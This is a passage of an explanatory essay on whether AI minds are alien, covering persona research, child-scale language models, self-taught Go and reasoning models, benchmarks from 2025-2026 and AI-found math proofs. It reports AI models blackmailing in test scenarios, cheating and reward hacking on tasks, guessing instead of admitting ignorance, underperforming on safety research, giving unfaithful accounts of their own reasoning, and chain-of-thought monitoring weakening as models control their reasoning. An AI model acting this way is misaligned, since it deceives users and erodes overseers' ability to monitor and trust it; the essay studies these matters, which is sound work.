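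A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked even better. Although the model never had to resist temptation itself, its own misbehaviour fell to about 1%, a rate that direct training had reached with 28 times as much text. It also did better on a separate, broader set of tests. When Claude did not rewrite the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

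In one experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different values, then gave both identical training in how to behave. The models ended up with different values. If motives came mainly from the transformer or from the task of predicting tokens, changing the documents shouldn't have made so much difference.

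The assistant's character does not carry over to every situation, however. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. People, by contrast, rarely become more willing to frame a colleague because they are called by the wrong name. The researchers think the model read the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs in such stories behave. This fits better with the view of the model as an author who writes Claude differently from other AIs than with the view of an assistant as a single person whose values stay the same everywhere. Lindsey's December update similarly reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

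### The case for strange drives

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training a system to act in a certain way doesn't make it want what its trainers want. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, and this produced a taste for sugar, which helped them survive when food was scarce. Humans later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, and someone who knew only what selection had favoured would be unlikely to have predicted it.

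Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to acquire drives with a similarly loose connection to its training. They think these drives might look harmless while the AI has few options, then have terrible results once it is powerful enough to satisfy them fully. Good behaviour in a chatbot doesn't reassure them, because they think it can learn to imitate a character without acquiring that character's drives, as an actress can learn to play a drunk without drinking.

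Pope's objections to comparing evolution with training apply here too. The experiments on insecure code also give some reason to doubt the prediction, since training that went wrong produced a stock villain rather than a strange new preference like the human taste for sucralose. But those experiments mostly used brief extra training on models that had learned nearly everything from text. Long reinforcement learning might produce different results. One commenter on Marks and colleagues' post suggested that GPT-4o's unhealthy hold over some users may have had no precedent in its training text, and that it had learned to keep people engaged. A router could keep users engaged by trying one character after another until they stayed, even if none of the characters had that goal.

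The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to Yudkowsky and Soares in the essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He allows that AI motives may be quite alien, but thinks safety requires much less than human values. In his view, an AI has to follow instructions and refuse to seize power in the situations it actually meets. Similarly, an image program can recognise cats in ordinary photographs even if the picture it rates most catlike looks like static to us.

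Carlsmith's argument is a reason to think alien motives are less dangerous, but not that they are less likely. How much it helps depends on what the AI does with its preferences. If the AI carries out ordinary tasks, its strange ideas about extreme cases may never matter. If it searches all possible futures for the one it rates highest, it will go straight to the extreme cases, like someone who asks the image program for its perfect cat. It is also hard to test how an AI would behave when it could really seize power, because a safe test has to prevent it from doing so.

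### What heavier reinforcement learning might change

Marks and colleagues give two reasons why assistants have stayed close to human characters so far. Post-training seems to add little that is fundamentally new, and a network that can already simulate people with goals can easily use that ability to meet its trainers' demands. But reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as when AlphaZero learned to win at chess without a human character to imitate. The more developers rely on such training, the greater the chance that a model will develop goals that don't come from any character it simulates.

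The task matters as well as the amount of training. A system that answers questions can do this well by imitating a helpful, knowledgeable person. There is no obvious character to imitate for a system that reads industrial sensors and runs hundreds of factories at once, so training it might reward something quite new.

A commenter involved in the forecast *AI 2027* expects heavy training to distort the Assistant instead of replacing it. For example, the meaning of "honest" might gradually change to allow falsehoods that help finish a task. One of the authors compared this to the forelimbs of mammals. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper have the same bones as their common ancestor's leg, but nobody could work out how to fly by looking at that leg. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the persona account is already incomplete and would be a risky basis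 for making superintelligence safe.

Marks and colleagues saw no decline in how well their model predicted assistants during 2025, though developers increased post-training substantially that year. They also point out that new models learn from text about older assistants, which may give later ones a familiar character to build on. But they based their judgement about 2025 on impression rather than measurement. Researchers could check it by repeating the coin-flip test as reinforcement learning increases, using outcomes that would matter to a system trained to finish tasks but not to any character it had read about.

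## Experiments that change how models are trained

The insecure-code experiment and others like it made small changes to networks that had already trained on a vast amount of text. Researchers have tested the origin claim more directly by changing the whole training process. Some have trained models on what a child hears, and others have trained models without human examples. If models are odd because of how developers make them, the first kind should turn out more childlike and the second kind stranger.

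### A child's share of words

Children hear roughly 10 million to 100 million words in their early years, but many current language models train on a trillion or more. Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train models on about as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes 32 models from the third round, which set limits of 10 million and 100 million words. The organisers' larger text collection includes 29 million words of conversation with children, and most of the rest is children's stories, film subtitles and simplified encyclopaedia articles.

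The usual grammar test uses pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and counts how often a model gives the correct one a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared results from BabyLM and related studies. The best model got 81% of the pairs right after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people get close to 90%.

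Models can learn much of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but they do much worse on some constructions that children master with little evidence. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, a child moves "can" to the front, although "is" comes earlier in the sentence. Small models trained on conversations with children tended to follow the simpler rule of moving whichever verb comes first, which gives "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Children make many mistakes with questions, but they rarely make this one.

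The best model's training was also less childlike than its word count suggests. It learned partly by filling gaps in sentences using the words on both sides, whereas a listener hears the words in order. Some of its text came from educational web pages and from a collection written by another language model. A GPT-2 model that only predicted the next word scored 75% after 100 million words, 11 points lower than the best model. The current rules also let a model go through its text up to ten times, so a limit of 100 million words allows up to a billion words of training.

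Charpentier and colleagues scored human-likeness separately from accuracy. They checked, for example, whether people read more slowly at words to which a model gave low probability, and whether the model's past tense for a made-up verb such as "veed" matched the one people preferred. Among entries limited to 10 million words of training text, the most accurate model scored 58.3 for accuracy and only 8.4 for human-likeness. A close variant of it scored 58.0 and 26.7. If a small change in training can triple the human-likeness score while barely changing accuracy, a single human-likeness score is weak evidence about whether a model learns as people do.

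GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same score on the grammar test whether the text was conversation with children or Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn differently, since a good model of a child ought to respond to childlike input. But *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) found that the kind of text can matter. The study removed information about syntax from the training text and tested how well models still learned the meanings of verbs. The removal did less harm to models trained on speech than to models trained on writing. This was also true of speech between adults, so the advantage may have little to do with how people talk to children.

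Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained small models, each on 100,000 words from one of 16 children's homes. On average, a model predicted new speech from the home it was trained on much better than speech from the others. About 95% of this advantage came from words missing from the model's training text, which can include names and household terms. Grammar scores differed little between homes, and a simple program that counts short runs of words reproduced most of the pattern. At this scale, training on a different home's speech changed a model's vocabulary but apparently not how it learned.

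### Vocabulary that doesn't speed up

A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured this speed-up from parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. His formula for the probability $P$ that a child says a given word at age $t$ is

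$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \xi + \kappa\log\frac{t}{a_0} + \log H - \delta$$

Here $\xi$ is the child's basic efficiency, $\delta$ is the word's difficulty, and the constants $a_0$ and $H$ are a reference age and the number of waking hours. The important number is $\kappa$, because an hour of listening counts as much at age two as at age one if $\kappa$ is 1, and later hours count for more if it is higher.

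Frank's estimates of $\kappa$ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If a child has a 50% chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months, the chance at 22 months would be 52% with a $\kappa$ of 1 and 73% with a $\kappa$ of 10.6. Frank also trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. He found values around 1, which means the models kept learning but didn't get better at it.

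Children's word learning may speed up because their brains mature, or because the words they already know help them work out new ones. Large language models have a similar ability to the second, since they can pick up a new word from the text they are given. But according to research that Charpentier and colleagues cite, the circuits for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Training a model on only as many words as a child encounters may therefore make it less like a child in this respect.

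Models learn words in an order that is only partly like children's. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on speech from 20 families and found that the probabilities the models gave to individual words correlated with children's learning of those words. Any learner that picks up common words first would show some of this correlation. In 2022 Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen found that a word's frequency affected language models' learning far more than children's, while whether the word named something concrete affected it much less. Transformers and an older kind of recurrent network followed similar patterns, so the transformer architecture is probably not the cause of these differences from children.

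Feng and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on all 20 families' speech, about 2.8 million tokens. It scored 67% on a simple grammar test and 50% on a test of everyday knowledge about people and objects, where guessing would score 50% on either test. Children learn most of this everyday knowledge by living in a house, and people seldom say it aloud.

### Through a child's camera

A camera on a child's head can supply some of what transcripts leave out. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child's camera, along with what people said at the time. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking hours. Given a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's videos, the network chose the right frame about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With pictures of objects from outside the child's home, it was right about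 35% of the time.

This was a success for so little data, and it showed that a network can connect some words to things without any built-in knowledge of language. But *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) points out that the network received transcripts, so unlike a baby, it never had to find the words in a stream of sound. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) later used automatic transcription to expand the data sevenfold, covering all three children in the same set of recordings.

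Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, trained two kinds of network on 863 hours of children's video and gave them harder tests of matching words and sentences to pictures. The networks scored 50.5% and 53.6%, where guessing would get 50%. The same designs scored 62% and 67% after training on a similar amount of captioned photographs. The tests used pictures from outside the children's homes, which probably partly explains why the results differ from Vong's.

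Lin and colleagues blame the weak match between what a child sees and what people say. A caption describes its photograph, but a parent may ask "Did you like it?" about a biscuit the child has already eaten. To measure the effect, the researchers gave photographs the wrong captions. The better design's score fell only from 66.5% to 64.6% when half the captions were wrong, but to 48.8% when all were. By their measure, the match in the children's videos was close to random.

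Children learn from this kind of material. They can follow a parent's gaze, notice pointing, and remember what everyone was doing a minute ago, and Lin and colleagues suggest building similar abilities into networks. Adding visual input was evidently not enough. Training on pictures also did little or nothing to improve the part of the network that handled text, but the network barely connected words with pictures, so this result doesn't show how much a better connection would help.

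### Go with and without human games

Go provides a cleaner experiment in the other direction. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate human moves in about 30 million positions, then improved it by having it play itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero, announced the following year, was given the rules and began by playing random moves. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person playing five games a day would need about 2,700 years to play that many. AlphaGo Zero then won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi.

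AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, but it also had a better network. DeepMind estimated that two design improvements each added about 600 Elo points, and a player with a 600-point lead wins about 97% of games. To isolate the effect of the human games, the team also trained a network of the new design on them. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one beat it within a day of training.

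Training without human games changed AlphaGo Zero's style of play less than its strength. It rediscovered many of the corner sequences that human experts use, though it came to prefer some variations of its own. It differed more from humans in the order it learned things. Beginners soon learn about ladders, which are zigzag chases across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. The earlier AlphaGo, which did learn from human games, also played unconventional moves. In its second game against Lee, it made a move that its network estimated had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human player.

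Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that professional Go players made better and more novel moves after strong Go programs appeared. Chess grandmasters also improved by studying AlphaZero's ideas. Together, these findings suggest that people can close some of the gap between human and machine cognition by learning from machines.

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned by playing itself. They found that KataGo often misjudged groups of stones that form a circle and let an opponent surround and capture them, a danger that a decent human player would have seen. A strong amateur learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 games out of 15.

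In 2024 another team that included Gleave replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, and the new program still had the weakness, so the network's design wasn't the whole cause. Training on human games might not have fixed it either, since such circles are rare when people play each other.

### Reasoning learned from rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied a similar idea to language models. It trained a base model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers in a required layout, without first showing the model worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored over 70% on a difficult American school mathematics contest, up from the base model's 15.6%. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. The chains of thought were also hard to read and mixed languages.

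People who share two languages also mix them, and DeepSeek had not rewarded R1-Zero for being understood. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly lowered accuracy, which suggests that training slightly favors less readable text, but developers could counter this with little loss of accuracy.

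Despite its name, R1-Zero is much less of a fresh start than AlphaGo Zero, because its base model had learned from human writing. Later in 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues found that the base model already sometimes stopped to reconsider its answers. Wang and colleagues, who made small models reason by having them begin with "Okay", also found that reinforcement learning of this kind had changed a model's predictions most in the first two tokens of an answer. When the base model continued from the trained model's opening, it was about as accurate as the trained model. Much heavier training could change far more, as it did in Go.

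### When written reasoning becomes a worse guide

If rewards do pull models away from human habits, the chain of thought is an obvious place to look for the change. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how well a monitor can spot misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. In the accompanying paper, Melody Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, had not materially reduced monitors' ability to do this.

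By September 2026, Pachocki was less comfortable, and wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and controlling it. And better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

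All of these reasons could hold even if the model kept writing ordinary English. It could do more of its reasoning outside the text, which would make its written reasoning weaker evidence both for and against an alien mind. Pachocki hopes that better training and monitors that also read internal activity can help.

In *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong discussion, contributors disagree about the odd wording in reasoning transcripts from OpenAI's o3. One thinks almost all of the transcripts contain some of it and that later models may have inherited it. Another is reluctant to infer from one model's habits where reinforcement learning leads. Comparing several companies' models before and after the same amount of training would be a better guide than o3 alone.

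### An experiment that would separate the causes

Attempts to make models more childlike have failed in several ways, but they don't show that the difference between machine and human cognition is permanent. The models are small, so some of their failures may come from size. Entrants to the BabyLM contest also changed the text, the network and the training goal together. Its 2026 rules also let entrants to the main contest use feedback from a larger teacher model, which may have trained on far more text than any child hears.

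There are also few measures of human-likeness. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists 13 tasks in the official 2026 evaluation that measure accuracy and two that compare models with people, on reading times and the age at which children learn words. Neither comparison would show whether a model makes the kind of error that GPT-4 made with shift ciphers.

To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary the data, the training goal and the network independently. Two options for each would give eight systems. The data could be family conversation or the same number of words from an encyclopaedia. The goal could be prediction alone or prediction followed by long reinforcement learning. Both goals include prediction because a language model rarely starts learning from rewards alone. The network could be a transformer or a recurrent design. Researchers could also vary whether the model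 reads bytes or tokens.

All eight would then take new tests alongside people, and the researchers would measure shared errors with Geirhos and colleagues' score, on which 0 is chance overlap and 1 is identical errors. These scores are invented:

| Data | Training goal | Transformer | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family conversation | Prediction | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Family conversation | Prediction, then rewards | 0.20 | 0.22 |
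| Encyclopaedia | Prediction | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Encyclopaedia | Prediction, then rewards | 0.10 | 0.12 |

In this example, the choice of network hardly matters, because it changes every score by 0.02. Someone who compared only the first transformer with the last would see the score fall by 0.20 and have no way to tell why. In the full table, changing the data alone lowers the score by 0.02, and adding rewards alone lowers it by 0.10. The other 0.08 appears only when both change, so in this example childlike data would reduce the effect of rewards.

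The systems would need similar overall accuracy, since a weak model makes many errors that have nothing to do with how it thinks. The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, but there are too few recorded conversations with children to train large models. According to Feng and colleagues, the main public archive has only about 29 million words of English. An experiment with models the size of commercial ones would have to compare other kinds of data, such as human writing and machine-generated text.

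If every system made the same strange errors, the cause would probably be something they all share, such as the lack of a body or the way training adjusts their parameters. Sutton's plan for machines that learn from their own experience would change more of those shared features than BabyLM does, but researchers would need an experiment like this one to learn which changes mattered.

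## The record of deployed systems, 2025 to 2026

AI companies run a less controlled version of that experiment whenever they release a model. They change the data, the rewards, the network and the surrounding software all at once, and rarely say exactly what they changed. Outsiders can tell from the results whether a particular gap between machines and people has closed and which abilities lag behind, but not why.

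People have uneven abilities too, so unevenness in AI systems supports the difference claim only if the systems are weak where people usually aren't. It supports the permanence claim only if they stay weak there.

### Freelance projects, long tasks and new games

In October 2025, Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index has 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

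The best agent at the time, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* presented this as a reality check and stressed that agents failed at 97% of the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, by the summer of 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects.

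The agents in the summer tests also had better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, so part of the gain may have come from that software rather than from the model. And the score doesn't show whether the other 141 projects went wrong in ways that a human freelancer's work might go wrong.

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how long a task they can complete. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and defined a model's time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR explained in its *February 2026 progress report* that it had to find longer tasks because most of the original ones took people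 eight hours or less. In November 2026 it reported that horizons reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and were doubling about every 3.6 months.

At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold each year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, had found the same rate earlier and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November.

A time horizon assumes that what takes people longer is also harder for models. METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

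$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose two models both have a horizon of eight hours, but $\beta$ is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first completes 98% of one-hour tasks and the second only 74%. The second model fails at many tasks that people find quick, so its abilities are less like ours. Longer horizons show that models can do more of our work, but they don't show that the same tasks are hard for models and for people.

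We also can't tell from these figures how much of the gap has closed. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark scores may rank models correctly without measuring how much better one is than another. For example, the last few freelance projects could be harder for an agent than the first hundred.

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test consists of games whose workings the player has to discover. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation recalls predicting that even an AI that solved a game might need far more moves than a person. According to R&D World, every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9%, and by September 2026 it was using fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. It did this at considerable expense, with software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next.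 Griffiths attributed people's ability to learn from little experience to the limits of human life, but Astra did something similar without having a short life.

### Choosing between research ideas

Models have made much less progress at judging research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then scored them again. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident that one was clearly better. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. Fable 5 chose it 60% of the time, and the other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

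Some of the mistakes had little to do with the quality of the research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. This looks like a side effect of training models to do what a prompt asks, and developers could presumably reduce it.

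TASTE measures agreement with people, so a model with better but different judgement would also score badly. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before their discussions. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and complained that Fable had used very little computation. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

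A low score may not reflect what a model can do, either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If its successor does the same, the successor's score on TASTE may reflect its motives or training more than its judgement. An earlier test, *TastyBench*, found that models were bad at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations, but it also suggests that citations are a poor measure of good research.

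Another test of research judgement had the opposite result. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. It designed experiments for a coding agent to run and drew conclusions from the results. Compared with the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts, Opus used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently.

A model running experiments gets new information and can change its plans when a result is unexpected, but on TASTE it has to judge from the text alone. Developers can also reward a model for experiments that work, whereas it may take years to find out whether a proposal was worth pursuing. This fits Karpathy's view that models improve fastest at what a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found that progress had sped up on measures that mostly cover programming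 and mathematics, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

If hard-to-check judgement lags for this reason, the gap should last until developers find a good way to reward such judgement. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

Developers can also reopen a closed gap while improving something else. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often can't work out what its user wants, a weakness he thought models no longer had. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company still had work to do on making its models pleasant to work with, and said it would prioritize this. Both men were describing impressions rather than measurements.

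### Guessing and cheating

Some traits that people often attribute to language models in general differ enormously from one model to another. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. These are their figures from October to December 2026:

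| Test | Developer | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing wrongly | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Guessing wrongly | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Guessing wrongly | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Guessing wrongly | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Cheating | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Cheating | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Cheating | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
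| Cheating | xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Cheating | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Of every 100 questions a model fails to answer correctly, it would give wrong answers to 59 and decline 41 at Astra's rate, but give only four wrong answers at Argon's. Both companies start by training a network to predict text, so this training can't by itself force a model to make up answers. If one developer can largely remove a trait, the architecture doesn't make it inevitable.

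This argument doesn't work in reverse, because a flaw that every company's models share, such as trouble copying repetitive strings, may come from training methods or design choices that the companies adopted from one another.

Astra guesses most and cheats least, so guessing and cheating evidently don't come from a single strangeness. Both also have human counterparts. Students guess more when an exam has no penalty for wrong answers, and a company may accept more bad guesses in return for a few lucky ones.

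A low score on a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Astra did very well on the cheating test, but Mowshowitz warns its users about reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing what the person wanted. He says the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. The 25 scenarios may not include the kind of cheating he has in mind. The variation shows that developers can change these traits a great deal, but not that anyone has removed them in every setting.

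### A proof that looked alien at first

The case for alien strengths is strongest in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, almost all of which came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

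The conjecture concerns equations such as $x - y = 2$ and $y - z = 3$, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. If every equation can be true at once, the problem is easy, because any value for $x$ gives $y$, then $z$, and so on. But if 1% of the equations are wrong, a chain of 300 has only about a 5% chance of avoiding them all. Khot conjectured that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies just 1%. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

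Proofs of this kind usually replace each value with a long, redundant encoding, which a verifier checks in a few random places. One standard choice, the long code, records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the value, which takes 256 bits for a three-bit value. Another, the Hadamard code, records only eight of those answers.

The long code's advantage is that its answers are stable. If random errors flip each bit of a question with 1% probability, the long code's answer changes 1% of the time. An answer in the Hadamard code may depend on 100 bits of the question, in which case it changes about 43% of the time. So the Hadamard code, though more compact, tends to fail a noise test.

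The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), published the messages she sent him on the night of the release. She described "a completely new bizarre code" and "some alien craziness", and compared the paper to the work of someone on psychedelics. She found it impossible to read without help from AI.

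Moshkovitz then studied the proof with Khot, other experts and GPT-6 Astra. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) includes her summary from 30 October, in which she calls the main innovation "Hadamard with a noise test". Within a month, an idea that seemed alien on the first night had a fairly ordinary name, made of two terms every specialist already knew. In November she gave a three-hour public lecture that explained the new code and how it avoids the older codes' limitations, though she didn't get to the last part of the argument.

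People had also come close to the result. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September. Three days later, he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page proof of a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), Minzer had spent seven years on related problems, and the team's proof also relied on a new code of its own. People could evidently invent a strange code too, though the model's code gave a stronger result.

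### Familiar methods in unexpected places

Other mathematicians found more that was familiar in the proofs. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment by Roman Sauer. A favourite trick of his is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found the trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he said could not be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and was stunned.

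Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, describes an earlier case. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model refuted his conjectured answer using advanced results from algebraic number theory, a field few people would have expected the problem to need. Its construction beat the conjectured limit by a tiny amount. The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved the result considerably, so at least one person understood the idea well enough to extend it.

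The October release also included a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But they also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without proving the full Riemann hypothesis. People working on another problem, about equations with solutions in fractions, had been looking for a particular kind of formula that would pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, but the model's proof does not need one.

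Henry Yuen had a more mixed reaction to an August proof about games played with quantum systems. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that the proof starts where his own 2016 paper left off and uses tricks that specialists in other fields probably collectively know, but then makes a leap he couldn't explain. He expected that he could check the calculations in an afternoon and still not see why anyone would have tried that approach.

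Part of the strangeness comes from the writing. Yuen complains that the paper spends pages on routine preparation and then introduces its most important step as if it were obvious. Bad writing can make an ordinary idea look alien, and human proofs can be badly written too. When Claude models proved a conjecture of Aaronson's about quantum computing in the autumn, four researchers soon produced what Aaronson called a beautiful-looking explanation. He thinks people would very likely have found a proof within some more years.

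### Unlike us in kind, or in speed and breadth?

The models are faster than mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported in April that people working with AI were doing in a day what might once have taken them weeks or months. Leech and colleagues report that by October, a typical result in OpenAI's release had taken about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, at a cost they estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

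Models are also trained on more fields than any person could master. Number theory, ergodic theory and operator theory each take years to learn, and a mathematician who masters one usually knows little about the others. A model trained on all three can apply a method from one to a problem in another. The result may look like an inexplicable leap to a specialist in the second field, but a natural step to a specialist in the first. Yuen asked to hear from experts who find the calculations familiar. If any respond, what puzzled him is evidence of the model's breadth rather than of an alien way of thinking.

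Breadth explains the code in the Unique Games proof less well, since an expert in the right field considered the code new. But people invent new constructions too, and this one became easier to follow with a few weeks' study, much as grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's chess ideas. A better sign of a difference in kind would be a computer-checked proof that still seemed like a series of lucky accidents to experts who had studied it for years. It is too early to know whether any of the 2026 proofs will be like that.

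A readable proof also doesn't show how the model found it. Claude explained how it added 36 and 59 the way a person would, but its explanation was wrong. A proof has to be valid, but it doesn't have to follow the steps that led to it, and human mathematicians also leave out their false starts. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

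The failures might be more informative. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and made no publishable progress on roughly nine in ten. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success before its August release. If experts ranked all 4,000 problems by how close people were to solving them, and the model had mostly solved those near the top, it would look like a very fast and well-read mathematician. If it had often missed problems near the top and solved ones near the bottom, speed and wide reading would be a much less convincing explanation for its successes.
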